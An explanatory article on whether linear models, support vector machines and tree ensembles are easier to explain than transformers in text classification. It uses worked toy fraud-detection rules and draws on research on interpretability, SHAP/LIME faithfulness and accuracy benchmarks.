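# Are simpler text classifiers easier to explain than transformers, and what do SHAP and LIME show?

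## The claim, the models and the meanings of "interpretable"

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts documents into categories. Developers usually build one by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels people have already given to a collection of documents. Banks, insurers, hospitals, courts and regulators hold more text than their staff can read, and a classifier can pick out the complaints, notes or claims that need attention first. When the output affects someone's money, health or legal position, that person and whoever supervises the institution will often want to know the reason for it.

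The standard advice in response to this demand is that transformers, the family of neural networks behind today's large language models, are hard to explain, so high-stakes work should go to older models such as support vector machines, random forests or gradient-boosted trees. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (Akinde, Akinde and colleagues, 2026), which sorts tweets and student survey answers by emotion, recommends a linear support vector machine where auditing and legal compliance matter, and a random forest for "transparent and high-stakes applications". *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study, attributes the lasting popularity of these older models to their relative simplicity and interpretability. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), which presents a dataset of health disinformation, also favours word-count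 models over large language models because they are easier to explain.

Simpler classifiers are considered easier to explain largely because they have weights and importance scores that people can inspect, but a refused customer might learn nothing from them. Specialists also disagree about which models count as simple. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) groups ensembles, which include random forests and boosted trees, with deep learning as complex and hard to interpret. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) accepts that support vector machines and decision trees are interpretable on tables of numbers and categories, but says they are less so on text.

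The texts are ordinary documents tied to real financial or legal outcomes. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses 176,942 complaints about US bank accounts from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, to predict which ones would end with the company paying money, as about 15% did. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo, 2024) uses the short descriptions that borrowers wrote for 119,101 loans on the Lending Club platform to help predict default. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcome of 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal.

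### From text to numbers, and from numbers to a score

Support vector machines and tree models normally work on text as feature-based classifiers: they take a fixed list of measured properties of a document, and never see the word sequence itself. The crudest list records which words occur, or how often. A common refinement is TF-IDF, which scales a word's count down if the word is common everywhere. In the version that *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) gives, the value for a word is its frequency in the document multiplied by

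log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word).

Suppose a bank holds 10,000 messages, of which 5,000 contain "card" and 100 contain "stolen". With natural logarithms, the multiplier is about 0.7 for "card" and 4.6 for "stolen", so one occurrence of "stolen" counts more than six times as much as one of "card". Developers can also count short phrases or write measures by hand. Wang and colleagues built 14 such measures, including the number of dollar amounts in a complaint, the number of exclamation marks and the share of words in capitals.

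A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A word's contribution to a document's score is therefore its weight times its value, and *Explaining care need assessment surveys* uses a linear model as a readily explainable starting point for this reason. Logistic regression, the most familiar kind, produces a score in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", so zero means even chances. A support vector machine looks for the boundary between two categories that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Its linear form also has one weight per feature. Its kernel form scores a new document by its similarity to stored training examples, which allows a curved boundary but leaves no single weight for each word.

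A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "does 'stolen' occur?" and then "does 'not' occur?", with an answer at the end of each branch (a leaf). Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest grows its trees on random samples of the data. It then takes a majority vote among them, as *Classification of psychiatry clinical notes by diagnosis* describes. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the earlier trees' errors, and sums their outputs. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used gradient boosting programs.

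A transformer starts from the word sequence, which it splits into words or pieces of words (tokens). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then recalculates those lists layer by layer, mixing information from the other tokens into each one. By the last layer, the list for "stolen" in "card not stolen" differs from the list for "stolen" in "card stolen", because "not" has altered it. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, uses the words on both sides of each token, and Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo put its size at 340 million adjustable numbers. Developers take a model that has already learned general patterns of language and train it further on their own labelled documents. According to *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), TF-IDF does not reliably separate a routine administrative diplomatic cable from a restricted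 operational one, while a transformer can use the neighbouring words to tell them apart.

### Two rules for "card not stolen"

A small example shows how these models differ. A bank's classifier looks for fraud reports, and a customer writes "card not stolen". Each word on the classifier's list counts 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is in log-odds, so the probability that a message reports fraud is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). The classifier flags the message if this probability is above one half.

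Rule A: score = −2 + 0.5(card) − 1(not) + 3(stolen)

Rule B: score = −2 + 0.5(card) + 3(stolen)(1 − not)

Rule A is an additive model because its score is a sum of contributions, one per word. "Not" subtracts one point wherever it appears. Rule B contains an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In this rule, "not" cancels the three points for "stolen" and has no effect in a message without "stolen".

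| Message | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| card stolen | 1.5 (probability 0.82), flagged | 1.5 (probability 0.82), flagged |
| card not stolen | 0.5 (probability 0.62), flagged | −1.5 (probability 0.18), not flagged |
| card stolen, not lost | 0.5 (probability 0.62), flagged | −1.5 (probability 0.18), not flagged |

Rule B classifies the customer's message correctly, but Rule A does not. A developer could fix this by changing the weight of "not" in Rule A to −3, but that would take three points off every message containing "not", whatever the word negated. Rule B also makes a mistake in the last row, where it misses the fraud report "Card stolen, not lost". This message contains the same listed words as the customer's message ("lost" is not on the list), and although Rule B includes an interaction between words, it does not account for their order.

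### Three senses of transparency

Both rules are easy to understand, but other models of the same general type may not be. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected to assuming that they are. Researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and Lipton separated three things it might mean.

The strictest meaning is simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Rules A and B meet this standard. Lipton argues that no type of model meets it automatically, since a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large model can need little work for a single prediction. In the tribunal study, for example, Watson and colleagues trained linear models on 5,000 three-word phrases, which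 nobody can hold in mind at once, but their case summaries average about 80 tokens, so only a few dozen phrases can affect the prediction for a typical claim. In a tree ensemble, however, every input has to pass through every tree. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used LightGBM as a "transparent and interpretable baseline" for predicting loan default from tabular data. Their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with 63 leaves each, or 630,000 leaves in total, though training may well have stopped sooner.

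Lipton calls a weaker sense of "interpretable" decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The weight of 3 on "stolen" has such a meaning, and so does a tree's test for whether a complaint mentions more than $500. But a weight's meaning can depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity. Interactions between words also make decomposability harder to achieve, because there can be so many to keep track of. Rule B has one pair of words, but a vocabulary of 5,000 words contains about 12.5 million possible pairs.

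Finally, algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. This guarantee matters to an engineer who must retrain the system on new data, but it seems to offer little to a customer asking about one rejected complaint.

The claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is fairly safe when it concerns the training procedure. Otherwise, it depends on the number and kind of features. Lipton also sees a case for neural networks, because a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match their accuracy, while they work on raw data that people can recognise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three senses and calls interpretability ill-defined, and it limits the depth of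 its decision trees so that a person can simulate them.

### Readable inputs and a readable path

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate whether a person can understand a model's inputs from whether they can follow how it turns those inputs into an output. A model can do well on either one and badly on the other.

Watson and colleagues built linear classifiers whose inputs are legible three-word phrases, each with one weight. For comparison, they also used a transformer to turn each claim into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and trained a linear support vector machine on that list. This model's arithmetic is as simple as Rule A's, and anyone can print out its weights, but readers can't interpret them because the numbers in an embedding have no individual meanings.

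The opposite arrangement is common in finance. Wang and colleagues describe their hand-built measures as transparent and easy to interpret, which is fair, since anyone can count exclamation marks. But the measures then go into XGBoost, an ensemble of trees, along with many other features, which makes their effect on a prediction harder to trace. Some of the inputs are also hard to interpret. The sixth most important feature in the final model, ahead of the largest dollar amount in the complaint, is "company primary topic 9", which was generated by software that groups words that occur together. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo go further and feed a risk score from BERT into XGBoost alongside income and credit rating. An analyst can see how much the tree model relies on that score, but not what in the borrower's description produced it.

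To make the inputs legible, K and colleagues had a large language model turn intensive-care admission notes into answers to 50 fixed questions, such as the patient's age and current medications. They then trained a smaller language model to predict death from those answers. This lowered AUC, a measure of how well the predictions rank patients who died above those who survived, by roughly 2 to 3%. A doctor can check every answer against the notes, but how the second model uses the answers is as opaque as before.

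Readable inputs are still useful, even on their own. The tribunal summaries came from judgments written after the decision, and an audit of the 5,000 phrases found 200 that revealed the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A model trained on only those 200 phrases outperformed law PhD students who worked from the same summaries. Nobody could have compiled such a list from the numbers in an embedding. But people can disagree about what a readable phrase reveals. A language model sorted the phrases, and when a law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked a sample of 30, they agreed with each other on only 73%.

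### Explaining a black box or avoiding one

When people can't follow how a model gets from input to output, an institution can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. The usual methods are SHAP and LIME, which give each word a number, called an attribution, meant to show how much the word contributed to the result. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that for serious decisions, institutions should instead use directly interpretable models, which people can understand from the model's own parts.

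Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, so there would be no need for both. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in one case in ten, the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Even when an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, it can misrepresent how the model reached them. Rudin gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. The resulting explanation would be that a defendant is high-risk because they are black, even though the original model never used race.

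Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. It draws on more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. Based on such cases, Rudin suggests a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs as well.

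Rudin groups random forests and boosted trees with deep neural networks, as complex classifiers that logistic regression and short rule lists can often match in accuracy, so the argument does not favour random forests. The models Rudin has in mind for structured data are sparse, with few enough parts for a person to consider together, and it is doubtful that a linear model with thousands of word weights qualifies. The claim about accuracy also applies chiefly to structured data with naturally meaningful features, and a complaint letter is not structured in that way. Rudin did work with some text in a project on electrical failures in New York, whose messy data included free-text trouble tickets. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the main gains came from interpreting the results and reworking the data. That is encouraging, but it took a good deal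 of expert labour, and one project cannot show how often the same effort would improve results on other kinds of text.

### Faithful and plausible

Rudin's rearrest example depends on a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made explicit for language technology. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output and plausible if people find it convincing, and neither property guarantees the other.

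Rule A flags "card stolen, not lost". The faithful explanation is that the total started at −2, "stolen" added 3, "card" added 0.5, and "not" subtracted 1. It would be plausible to explain that the customer has ruled out an innocent loss, so theft is likely, but this would be false as an account of Rule A, which ignores "lost" and counts "not" as evidence against fraud.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need an explanation. People judge its plausibility instead. The worst case may be a judge who sees a rearrest prediction with a convincing but unfaithful explanation and takes that explanation for the model's real reasoning. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), a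 study of a transformer on 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, also warns that such an explanation can look principled while it hides biased or arbitrary reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept Rudin's premise that an explanation, being an approximation, loses information, but they disagree with Rudin about how to respond. Since perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs, so that people can decide when it is good enough to use. They also think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Researchers once treated attention weights, numbers inside a neural network that govern how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The claim is trivial to check for Rule A, because the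 weights are the whole calculation. A random forest's importance scores only summarise the trees, so an institution that relies on them has to show how much of the forest's behaviour they capture.

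## What can be read directly from linear models, support vector machines and tree ensembles

### Linear models

Rule A is the easiest kind of classifier to explain because a list of its weights describes it completely. A bank can also use the list to work out how the rule would treat other messages. For example, deleting "stolen" from "card not stolen" would lower the score from 0.5 to −2.5.

Larger linear models work the same way. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a linear support vector machine to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, using the TF-IDF values of 10,000 words and short phrases. The word "excellent" raises a review's score and "boring" lowers it. These contributions explain the score and the label, but not necessarily the probability that the software reports. Scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, gets probabilities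 by fitting a second model to the scores, according to its guide *Support Vector Machines*. As a result, it can label a text positive while giving that label a probability below one half.

Weights become harder to interpret when words tend to occur together. Suppose "stolen" and "police" always appear together in the training messages. Rule A could then give 3 points to "stolen" alone, 1.5 to each word, or even +5 to "stolen" and −2 to "police", and every training message would get the same score. The weights would still show exactly how the model scores a new message. But an analyst who saw −2 beside "police" might conclude that people who mention the police are less likely to be reporting fraud, which the data would not support.

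The version that training produces depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A common penalty, L2, adds up the squares of the weights. Splitting the 3 points evenly gives a penalty of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, while giving them all to one word gives 9, so L2 favours the even split. Another penalty, L1, adds up the weights' absolute sizes. Both arrangements then give 3, and training may drop one of the words altogether. In scikit-learn, the setting C controls the strength of the penalty. With L1, a higher C brings more words into the model, and a low enough C sets every weight to zero. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get different lists of important words, even if their models classify nearly every message the same way.

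A linear model can also have too many weights to read, perhaps 10,000, so people look at the top few, which can mislead them. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, sorted descriptions of medical devices from China's regulator into three risk classes. One of their models was naive Bayes, which is also linear because it adds up a log-probability for each word in each class. "Product" has the highest score for the highest-risk class, −5.69, but it scores −5.94 for the medium-risk class, and only the difference of 0.25 affects the choice between the two. "Consists" is among the top ten words for both classes, but its score is 0.40 higher for medium risk, so it counts against high risk despite being on the high-risk list.

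### Kernel support vector machines

A kernel support vector machine has no list of word weights, because it scores a new text x by its similarity to stored training texts, called support vectors:

score(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a stored text, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its category, αᵢ is its weight, K measures similarity and b is a constant. A common choice for K is the radial basis function (RBF), exp(−γ × squared distance), which equals 1 for identical texts and shrinks towards 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by γ.

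Suppose the bank's machine stores only two messages, "card stolen", labelled fraud, and "card not stolen", labelled not fraud, with α = 1 for both, γ = 1 and b = 0. If each listed word is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, the squared distance between two messages is the number of listed words that appear in only one of them.

| Message | Similarity to "card stolen" | Similarity to "card not stolen" | Score |
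|---|---|---|---|
| card stolen | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| card not stolen | 0.37 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| card | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| card not | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

Adding "not" lowers the score by about 1.3 when "stolen" is present and by about 0.5 when it is absent, so no single weight can describe its effect. When a user asked how to get the weights from an RBF model, the scikit-learn developer Mueller (2020) replied that kernel machines have none (*ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*). The linear support vector machine is an exception because its similarity measure multiplies matching word values and adds the products, so the sum over stored texts can be rearranged into one weight per word.

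An analyst can still look up which stored texts contributed most to a score. This might help spot a mislabelled training example, but it shows which messages the new one resembles, not which words most affected the score. In practice, a support vector machine may also store thousands of texts, each contributing only a little.

Advice to use "a support vector machine" is ambiguous, because only the linear kind has weights to audit. In *CaresAl at CT-DEB'26*, Hamnett, Igwezeke and colleagues (2026) predict which clinical trials have a raised risk of dosing errors. They got their best cross-validated results from an RBF support vector machine, which is nonlinear.

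### One tree and hundreds of trees

A decision tree can reproduce Rule B's decisions with two tests. It first checks for "stolen" and does not flag the message if the word is absent. If "stolen" is present, it checks for "not" and flags the message only if "not" is absent. It doesn't need to test for "card", which never changes Rule B's answer. A reader can follow the path for "card not stolen" and see that the tree did not flag the message because it contains "not".

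A tree can represent an interaction like this one with few leaves, but it needs many when many words each add a little evidence. Rule A gives a different score to each of the eight possible combinations of its three words, so a tree that reproduces those scores needs eight leaves. With 20 words, it could need more than a million. In ordinary documents the evidence is often spread over many words, which is one reason developers combine trees.

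The LightGBM model that Shanto and colleagues trained on film reviews has 150 trees with up to 63 leaves each, or up to 9,450 leaves in total. If the trees were evenly balanced, a review would pass through about six tests in each tree, or about 900 in total. An analyst could list all of these tests, but a common word may appear in dozens of them, combined with different words each time, so no single test would show what the word contributed.

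### Importance scores

Software for tree ensembles offers importance scores, which rank the features for the model as a whole. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes the usual ways to calculate them. Split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature. Gain is how much those splits reduced the model's error on the training data in total. Permutation importance is how much the finished model's error rises when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the test documents.

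These measures can disagree because they measure different things, and split count and gain can also be wrong about what they are meant to measure. Lundberg and colleagues show this with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second is the same except that a cough always adds 10, so cough matters more there. Yet the number of tests that use cough falls from two to one. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the error is squared error, cough's share of the gain also falls, from 67% to 44%. This happens because cough, now the more informative symptom, moves to the top of the tree. The test below it, which is now on fever, then gets the credit for separating patients with both symptoms from those with one. Permutation importance correctly ranks cough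 first in the second tree.

Gain also tends to overrate features with many distinct values. Scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* demonstrates this by adding a column of random numbers to Titanic passenger data and training a random forest to predict who survived. The forest fits its training data perfectly but is right about only 81% of the test passengers. A gain-type score ranks the random column among the most important features, while permutation importance on the test passengers puts it close to zero. The random numbers differ for every passenger, so the trees have many places to split, and gain counts any split that helps on the training data, even by chance. Requiring at least 20 passengers in each leaf lowered the random column's importance. Gain scores are probably prone to the same bias in a text classifier that mixes yes-or-no word features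 with finely graded ones, such as the share of capitals in a complaint.

Words that occur together make importance scores hard to interpret, as they do linear weights. A random forest considers only a random selection of features at each split, which can spread importance fairly evenly among correlated features, according to scikit-learn. "Stolen", "theft" and "thief" might then each look unimportant even if the forest depends heavily on the group. Shuffling "theft" can also understate its importance, because the model can often still rely on "stolen".

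Even an accurate ranking of features does not explain a single decision. Suppose Rule B correctly classifies 10,000 messages. "Not" occurs in 2,000 of them and "stolen" in 100, and five messages contain both. Shuffling "stolen" would produce about 170 errors, and shuffling "not" about 23. "Not" is therefore a minor feature by permutation importance, since shuffling it lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but it decided the outcome for the customer who wrote "card not stolen".

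The Saabas method, as Lundberg and colleagues call it, uses the tree itself to calculate how much each test contributed to a single decision. It starts from the average output and credits each test on the path with the resulting change in the average. For a patient with both symptoms, the first tree's average goes from 20 to 40 after the test for fever and to 80 after the test for cough, so cough gets 40 points. In the second tree, cough matters more but gets only 25 points because it is tested first. TreeSHAP, introduced in the same paper, avoids this dependence on the order of the tests by averaging over all possible orders.

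### How much computation an explanation takes

It is difficult to test the general claim that one kind of model is easier to explain than another, but computer scientists have tested a narrower version. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. Rule B's answer to "card not stolen" illustrates the main questions:

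- What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? Deleting "not" is enough.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer? The presence of "not" is enough, because no message containing it can score above −1.5.
- Given some of the facts, how many of the remaining possibilities would the model flag? If "stolen" is present, Rule B flags two of the four combinations of "card" and "not".

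A person can check all eight combinations of three words, but 5,000 words have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so a usable method needs a shortcut. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. In the table below, "fast" means that a method exists whose running time grows moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no such method works in every case, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most experts believe.

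| Question | One linear model | One decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Smallest guarantee | Fast | Hard | Harder still | Harder still |
| Counting possibilities | Hard | Fast | Hard | Hard |

In a linear model, no word's contribution depends on another's, so a program can sort the words by how strongly each supports the answer and work down from the top. Counting is hard because it amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without going over a weight limit, though fast methods can approximate the count closely, or compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Barceló and colleagues therefore found that neither linear models nor single trees were better overall, though both did better than neural networks on most questions. Tree ensembles, including random forests, fall into the same classes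 of difficulty as neural networks on all three questions.

Bassan and colleagues also asked whether shrinking a tree ensemble makes it easier to explain. Using fewer trees helps, but using smaller ones does not, since many tiny trees are still hard to explain. With only a few trees, a program can check every combination of one leaf from each. For trees with 63 leaves, there are 3,969 combinations with two trees, about 250,000 with three and about 10²⁷⁰ with 150. Using fewer trees does not make the smallest guarantee easy to find, because finding it is already hard for a single tree. Reducing the number of models helps far less with linear models, since finding the smallest change is already hard when two of them vote together.

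The practical advice in that paper is to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. This makes sense for a program that calculates explanations, but a person may find a deep tree no easier to follow. Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have captured what people mean by interpretability. Their results also concern the worst case, so a particular forest may be much easier to explain. The type of output matters too. The ensembles in these proofs vote on a final answer, while TreeSHAP is fast because it explains a score that sums the trees' contributions.

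### When the features themselves are opaque

The explanations so far have relied on features that people understand, such as words, phrases or other measurements, but many recent "simple" text classifiers don't use such features. Han and colleagues trained a random forest and XGBoost on embeddings, the 768 numbers that BERT produced for each device description, and used TreeSHAP to divide the output among those numbers. The result can be perfectly accurate about the trees but show only that, for example, number 412 raised the predicted risk. That doesn't help a manufacturer who wants to know what in the description led to a high-risk classification. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions belong to the embedding, not to individual words, but they still list XGBoost among the models with the best balance of accuracy, interpretability and cost.

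Hamnett and colleagues face the same problem. They convert each clinical trial's registration text into an embedding with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical literature, and add a few categorical features such as the trial's phase. They conclude that gradient boosting offers "greater interpretability" than neural networks and suits regulators who need transparency. However, they say in their limitations section that working out which patterns in the text drive the predictions remains an open challenge. They also praise logistic regression for its readable weights, but these can be interpreted only for features such as the trial's phase, not for the embedding.

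Replacing a transformer's final layer with a forest doesn't make the transformer any easier to explain. Changing one word can change every number in the embedding, so an analyst would have to explain both the trees and the transformer to trace a decision back to the text. The analyst can also delete words and watch how the output changes, but this works equally well on a transformer alone.

### Models that stay readable

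Some feature-based classifiers do remain directly interpretable. The simplest is a sparse linear model, in which an L1 penalty has set most of the weights to zero. If 40 words remain, a compliance officer can read the whole model and object to any of them. Such a model can even cope with some negation if the developer adds phrases to the list of features. Rule A, for example, could drop its penalty for "not" and gain one for the phrase "not stolen":

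score = −2 + 0.5(card) + 3(stolen) − 3(not stolen)

This version scores "card not stolen" at −1.5 and "card stolen, not lost" at 1.5, so it classifies both correctly, which neither of the original rules did. But it misses "wasn't stolen" and "not actually stolen", and a developer who adds a phrase for every variation soon has a long list again. Phrases of up to three words and special handling of negation both helped Shanto and colleagues' older models, but those models still often classified "not without its advantage" as negative.

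Generalized additive models relax the requirement that each feature has a single fixed weight. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, define them as

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ)

where each f is a function of one feature. An explainable boosting machine learns these functions with boosted trees. Since all the trees for one feature combine into a single curve, an analyst can plot the curve and ignore the trees. It might show that the chance of compensation rises with the number of dollar amounts in a complaint up to three and then levels off, which a single weight could not express.

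These models work better with measurements of a text than with individual words. If a feature only records whether a word is present or absent, its curve has two points, and a model built from such features is no more flexible than Rule A. To express Rule B, the model needs an extra term for "not" and "stolen" together. Developers can add and plot a few such terms, but not one for every pair of words in a large vocabulary.

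The form of the features also affects how much can be calculated. In the same analysis, Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change or the smallest guarantee is fast for explainable boosting machines if each feature has only a few possible values. It is hard in general with continuous values, such as those of TF-IDF, but a developer can avoid this by grouping the values into a few bands. Even with present-or-absent features, it is hard to determine whether a given feature can ever change the final yes-or-no answer. A word with a weight of zero is irrelevant, but a word with a small weight may or may not be able to move some possible message across the threshold. This could matter to a bank that must show that a customer's neighbourhood never affects the result.

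Short rule lists are the easiest to read. Rule B's behaviour fits in one sentence: "If the message contains 'not' and 'stolen', do not flag it; otherwise, if it contains 'stolen', flag it." Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS shows that such lists can work well on structured data. Text is harder because people can say the same thing in many ways, and Rule B will miss "someone took my card". Han and colleagues note that regulators have long used keyword rules, such as treating "implantable" as a sign of higher risk, but that experts must keep revising the rules by hand and the rules work poorly on new wording. Some of their results also suggest that a short rule may cover few cases. They searched for simple word conditions that nearly always determine their logistic regression's answer, and the one they found for low-risk devices, the presence of "instruments" and "used", was 97% reliable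 but applied to only 12% of cases.

Of the models usually recommended as simpler, linear models and linear support vector machines are easier to explain if their features are legible and few enough to check. Single small trees, rule lists and explainable boosting machines are too, within the same limits, but kernel support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees are not. Akinde and colleagues' recommendation of a linear support vector machine for auditing is therefore better supported than their recommendation of a random forest for high-stakes work. A forest trained on word counts has one advantage over a transformer, because its attributions refer to a fixed list of words that people can inspect. But calculating those attributions still requires a post-hoc method, as it does for a transformer.

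## What transformers gain in accuracy and what can be read inside them

A transformer processes each word based on the words around it, which makes it more accurate than a linear model on many texts but also harder to interpret.

### From a message to a score

To classify "card not stolen", a transformer first looks up an embedding for each token. In BERT, this is a list of 768 numbers that reflects the token and its position in the message.

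The model then updates these lists through a calculation called attention. It multiplies each token's list by tables of trained numbers to produce a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a match score, and the match scores determine how much of each token's value the model adds to the list it is updating. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, give the standard formula for these shares, which are the attention weights:

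softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d)

Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, and d is a scaling factor. Softmax raises e to the power of each match score and divides each result by their total, so a token's weights are positive and add up to one.

Suppose one number in the list for "stolen" measures evidence of theft and starts at 3. Suppose also that in "card not stolen", the match score of "stolen" is 3 with "not" and 0 with "card" and with itself. Its attention weight on "not" is e³ ÷ (e³ + 1 + 1) = 0.91. If "not" has a value of −3.3 and the other words have a value of 0, attention adds 0.91 × −3.3 = −3.0, which cancels the evidence. If the rest of the model adds −2, plus 0.5 for "card", as Rule B does, the final score is 3 − 3 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5.

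Rule B wrongly cleared "card stolen, not lost" because it ignores word order. A transformer can avoid this mistake because its match scores also depend on position. In the last row below, "not" comes after "stolen" and has a match score of −3.

| Message | Attention weight on "not" | Evidence of theft left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| card stolen | none | 3.00 | 1.50, flagged |
| card not stolen | 0.91 | 0.00 | −1.50, not flagged |
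| card stolen, not lost | 0.02 | 2.95 | 1.45, flagged |

This tiny model classifies all three messages correctly, while Rules A and B each get one wrong. In a real transformer, these numbers come from training on large amounts of text rather than being chosen by hand. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways, so the same calculation may also work for "wasn't stolen" or "someone took my card".

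As a result, "not" no longer has a weight of its own. It removes 3 points from one message and 0.05 from another, and it would remove nothing from a message that didn't mention theft. A real model also repeats the calculation many times. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so an 80-token summary of a tribunal case produces about 920,000 attention weights. BERT then calculates its score by applying a linear formula to the final list of numbers for a marker at the start of the text. That list depends on every token.

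### How much accuracy context adds

Many of the studies below report F1, which combines the share of a model's assignments to a category that are correct with the share of the category's documents that the model finds. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, while micro-F1 pools the decisions across all categories. All scores here are out of 100.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Linear Classifier* that some researchers were wrong to neglect word-count models when transformers became popular. They re-examined published results on six legal classification tasks and found that a linear support vector machine was within half a point of BERT on three of them. On US Supreme Court opinions, the linear model's micro-F1 was 78.2, compared with 68.3 for BERT and 76.6 for a transformer trained on case law. BERT led by 71.2 to 64.5 on a task using cases from the European Court of Human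 Rights, but adjusting the linear model's threshold for each category cut that lead to 2.6 points.

BERT did poorly partly because the documents were long and it reads only the first 512 tokens by default. When Lin and colleagues trained it on the human rights cases in the usual way, it took over five hours and scored 61.9, while a basic linear model took 28 seconds and scored 64.0. The earlier researchers got their better result by splitting each case into 64 segments and combining the outputs.

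Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared more models on 22 datasets. The table gives some of the macro-F1 scores. RoBERTa is a transformer similar to BERT, and Llama 3.1 is a large language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both, which means they trained them further on labelled examples from each dataset.

| Texts | Average words | Random forest | Linear support vector machine | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
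|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 96 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Scientific abstracts, by field | 201 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| Yelp reviews, by sentiment | 132 | 87.9 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Film review sentences, by sentiment | 19 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| Short questions, by type | 10 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Average of all 22 datasets | | 69.3 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 86.1 |

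The paper's summary reports a gain of about 7% for large language models over traditional models, but its individual scores imply a larger one. Llama 3.1 averages 11 points more than the linear support vector machine, and the much smaller RoBERTa achieves most of that gain.

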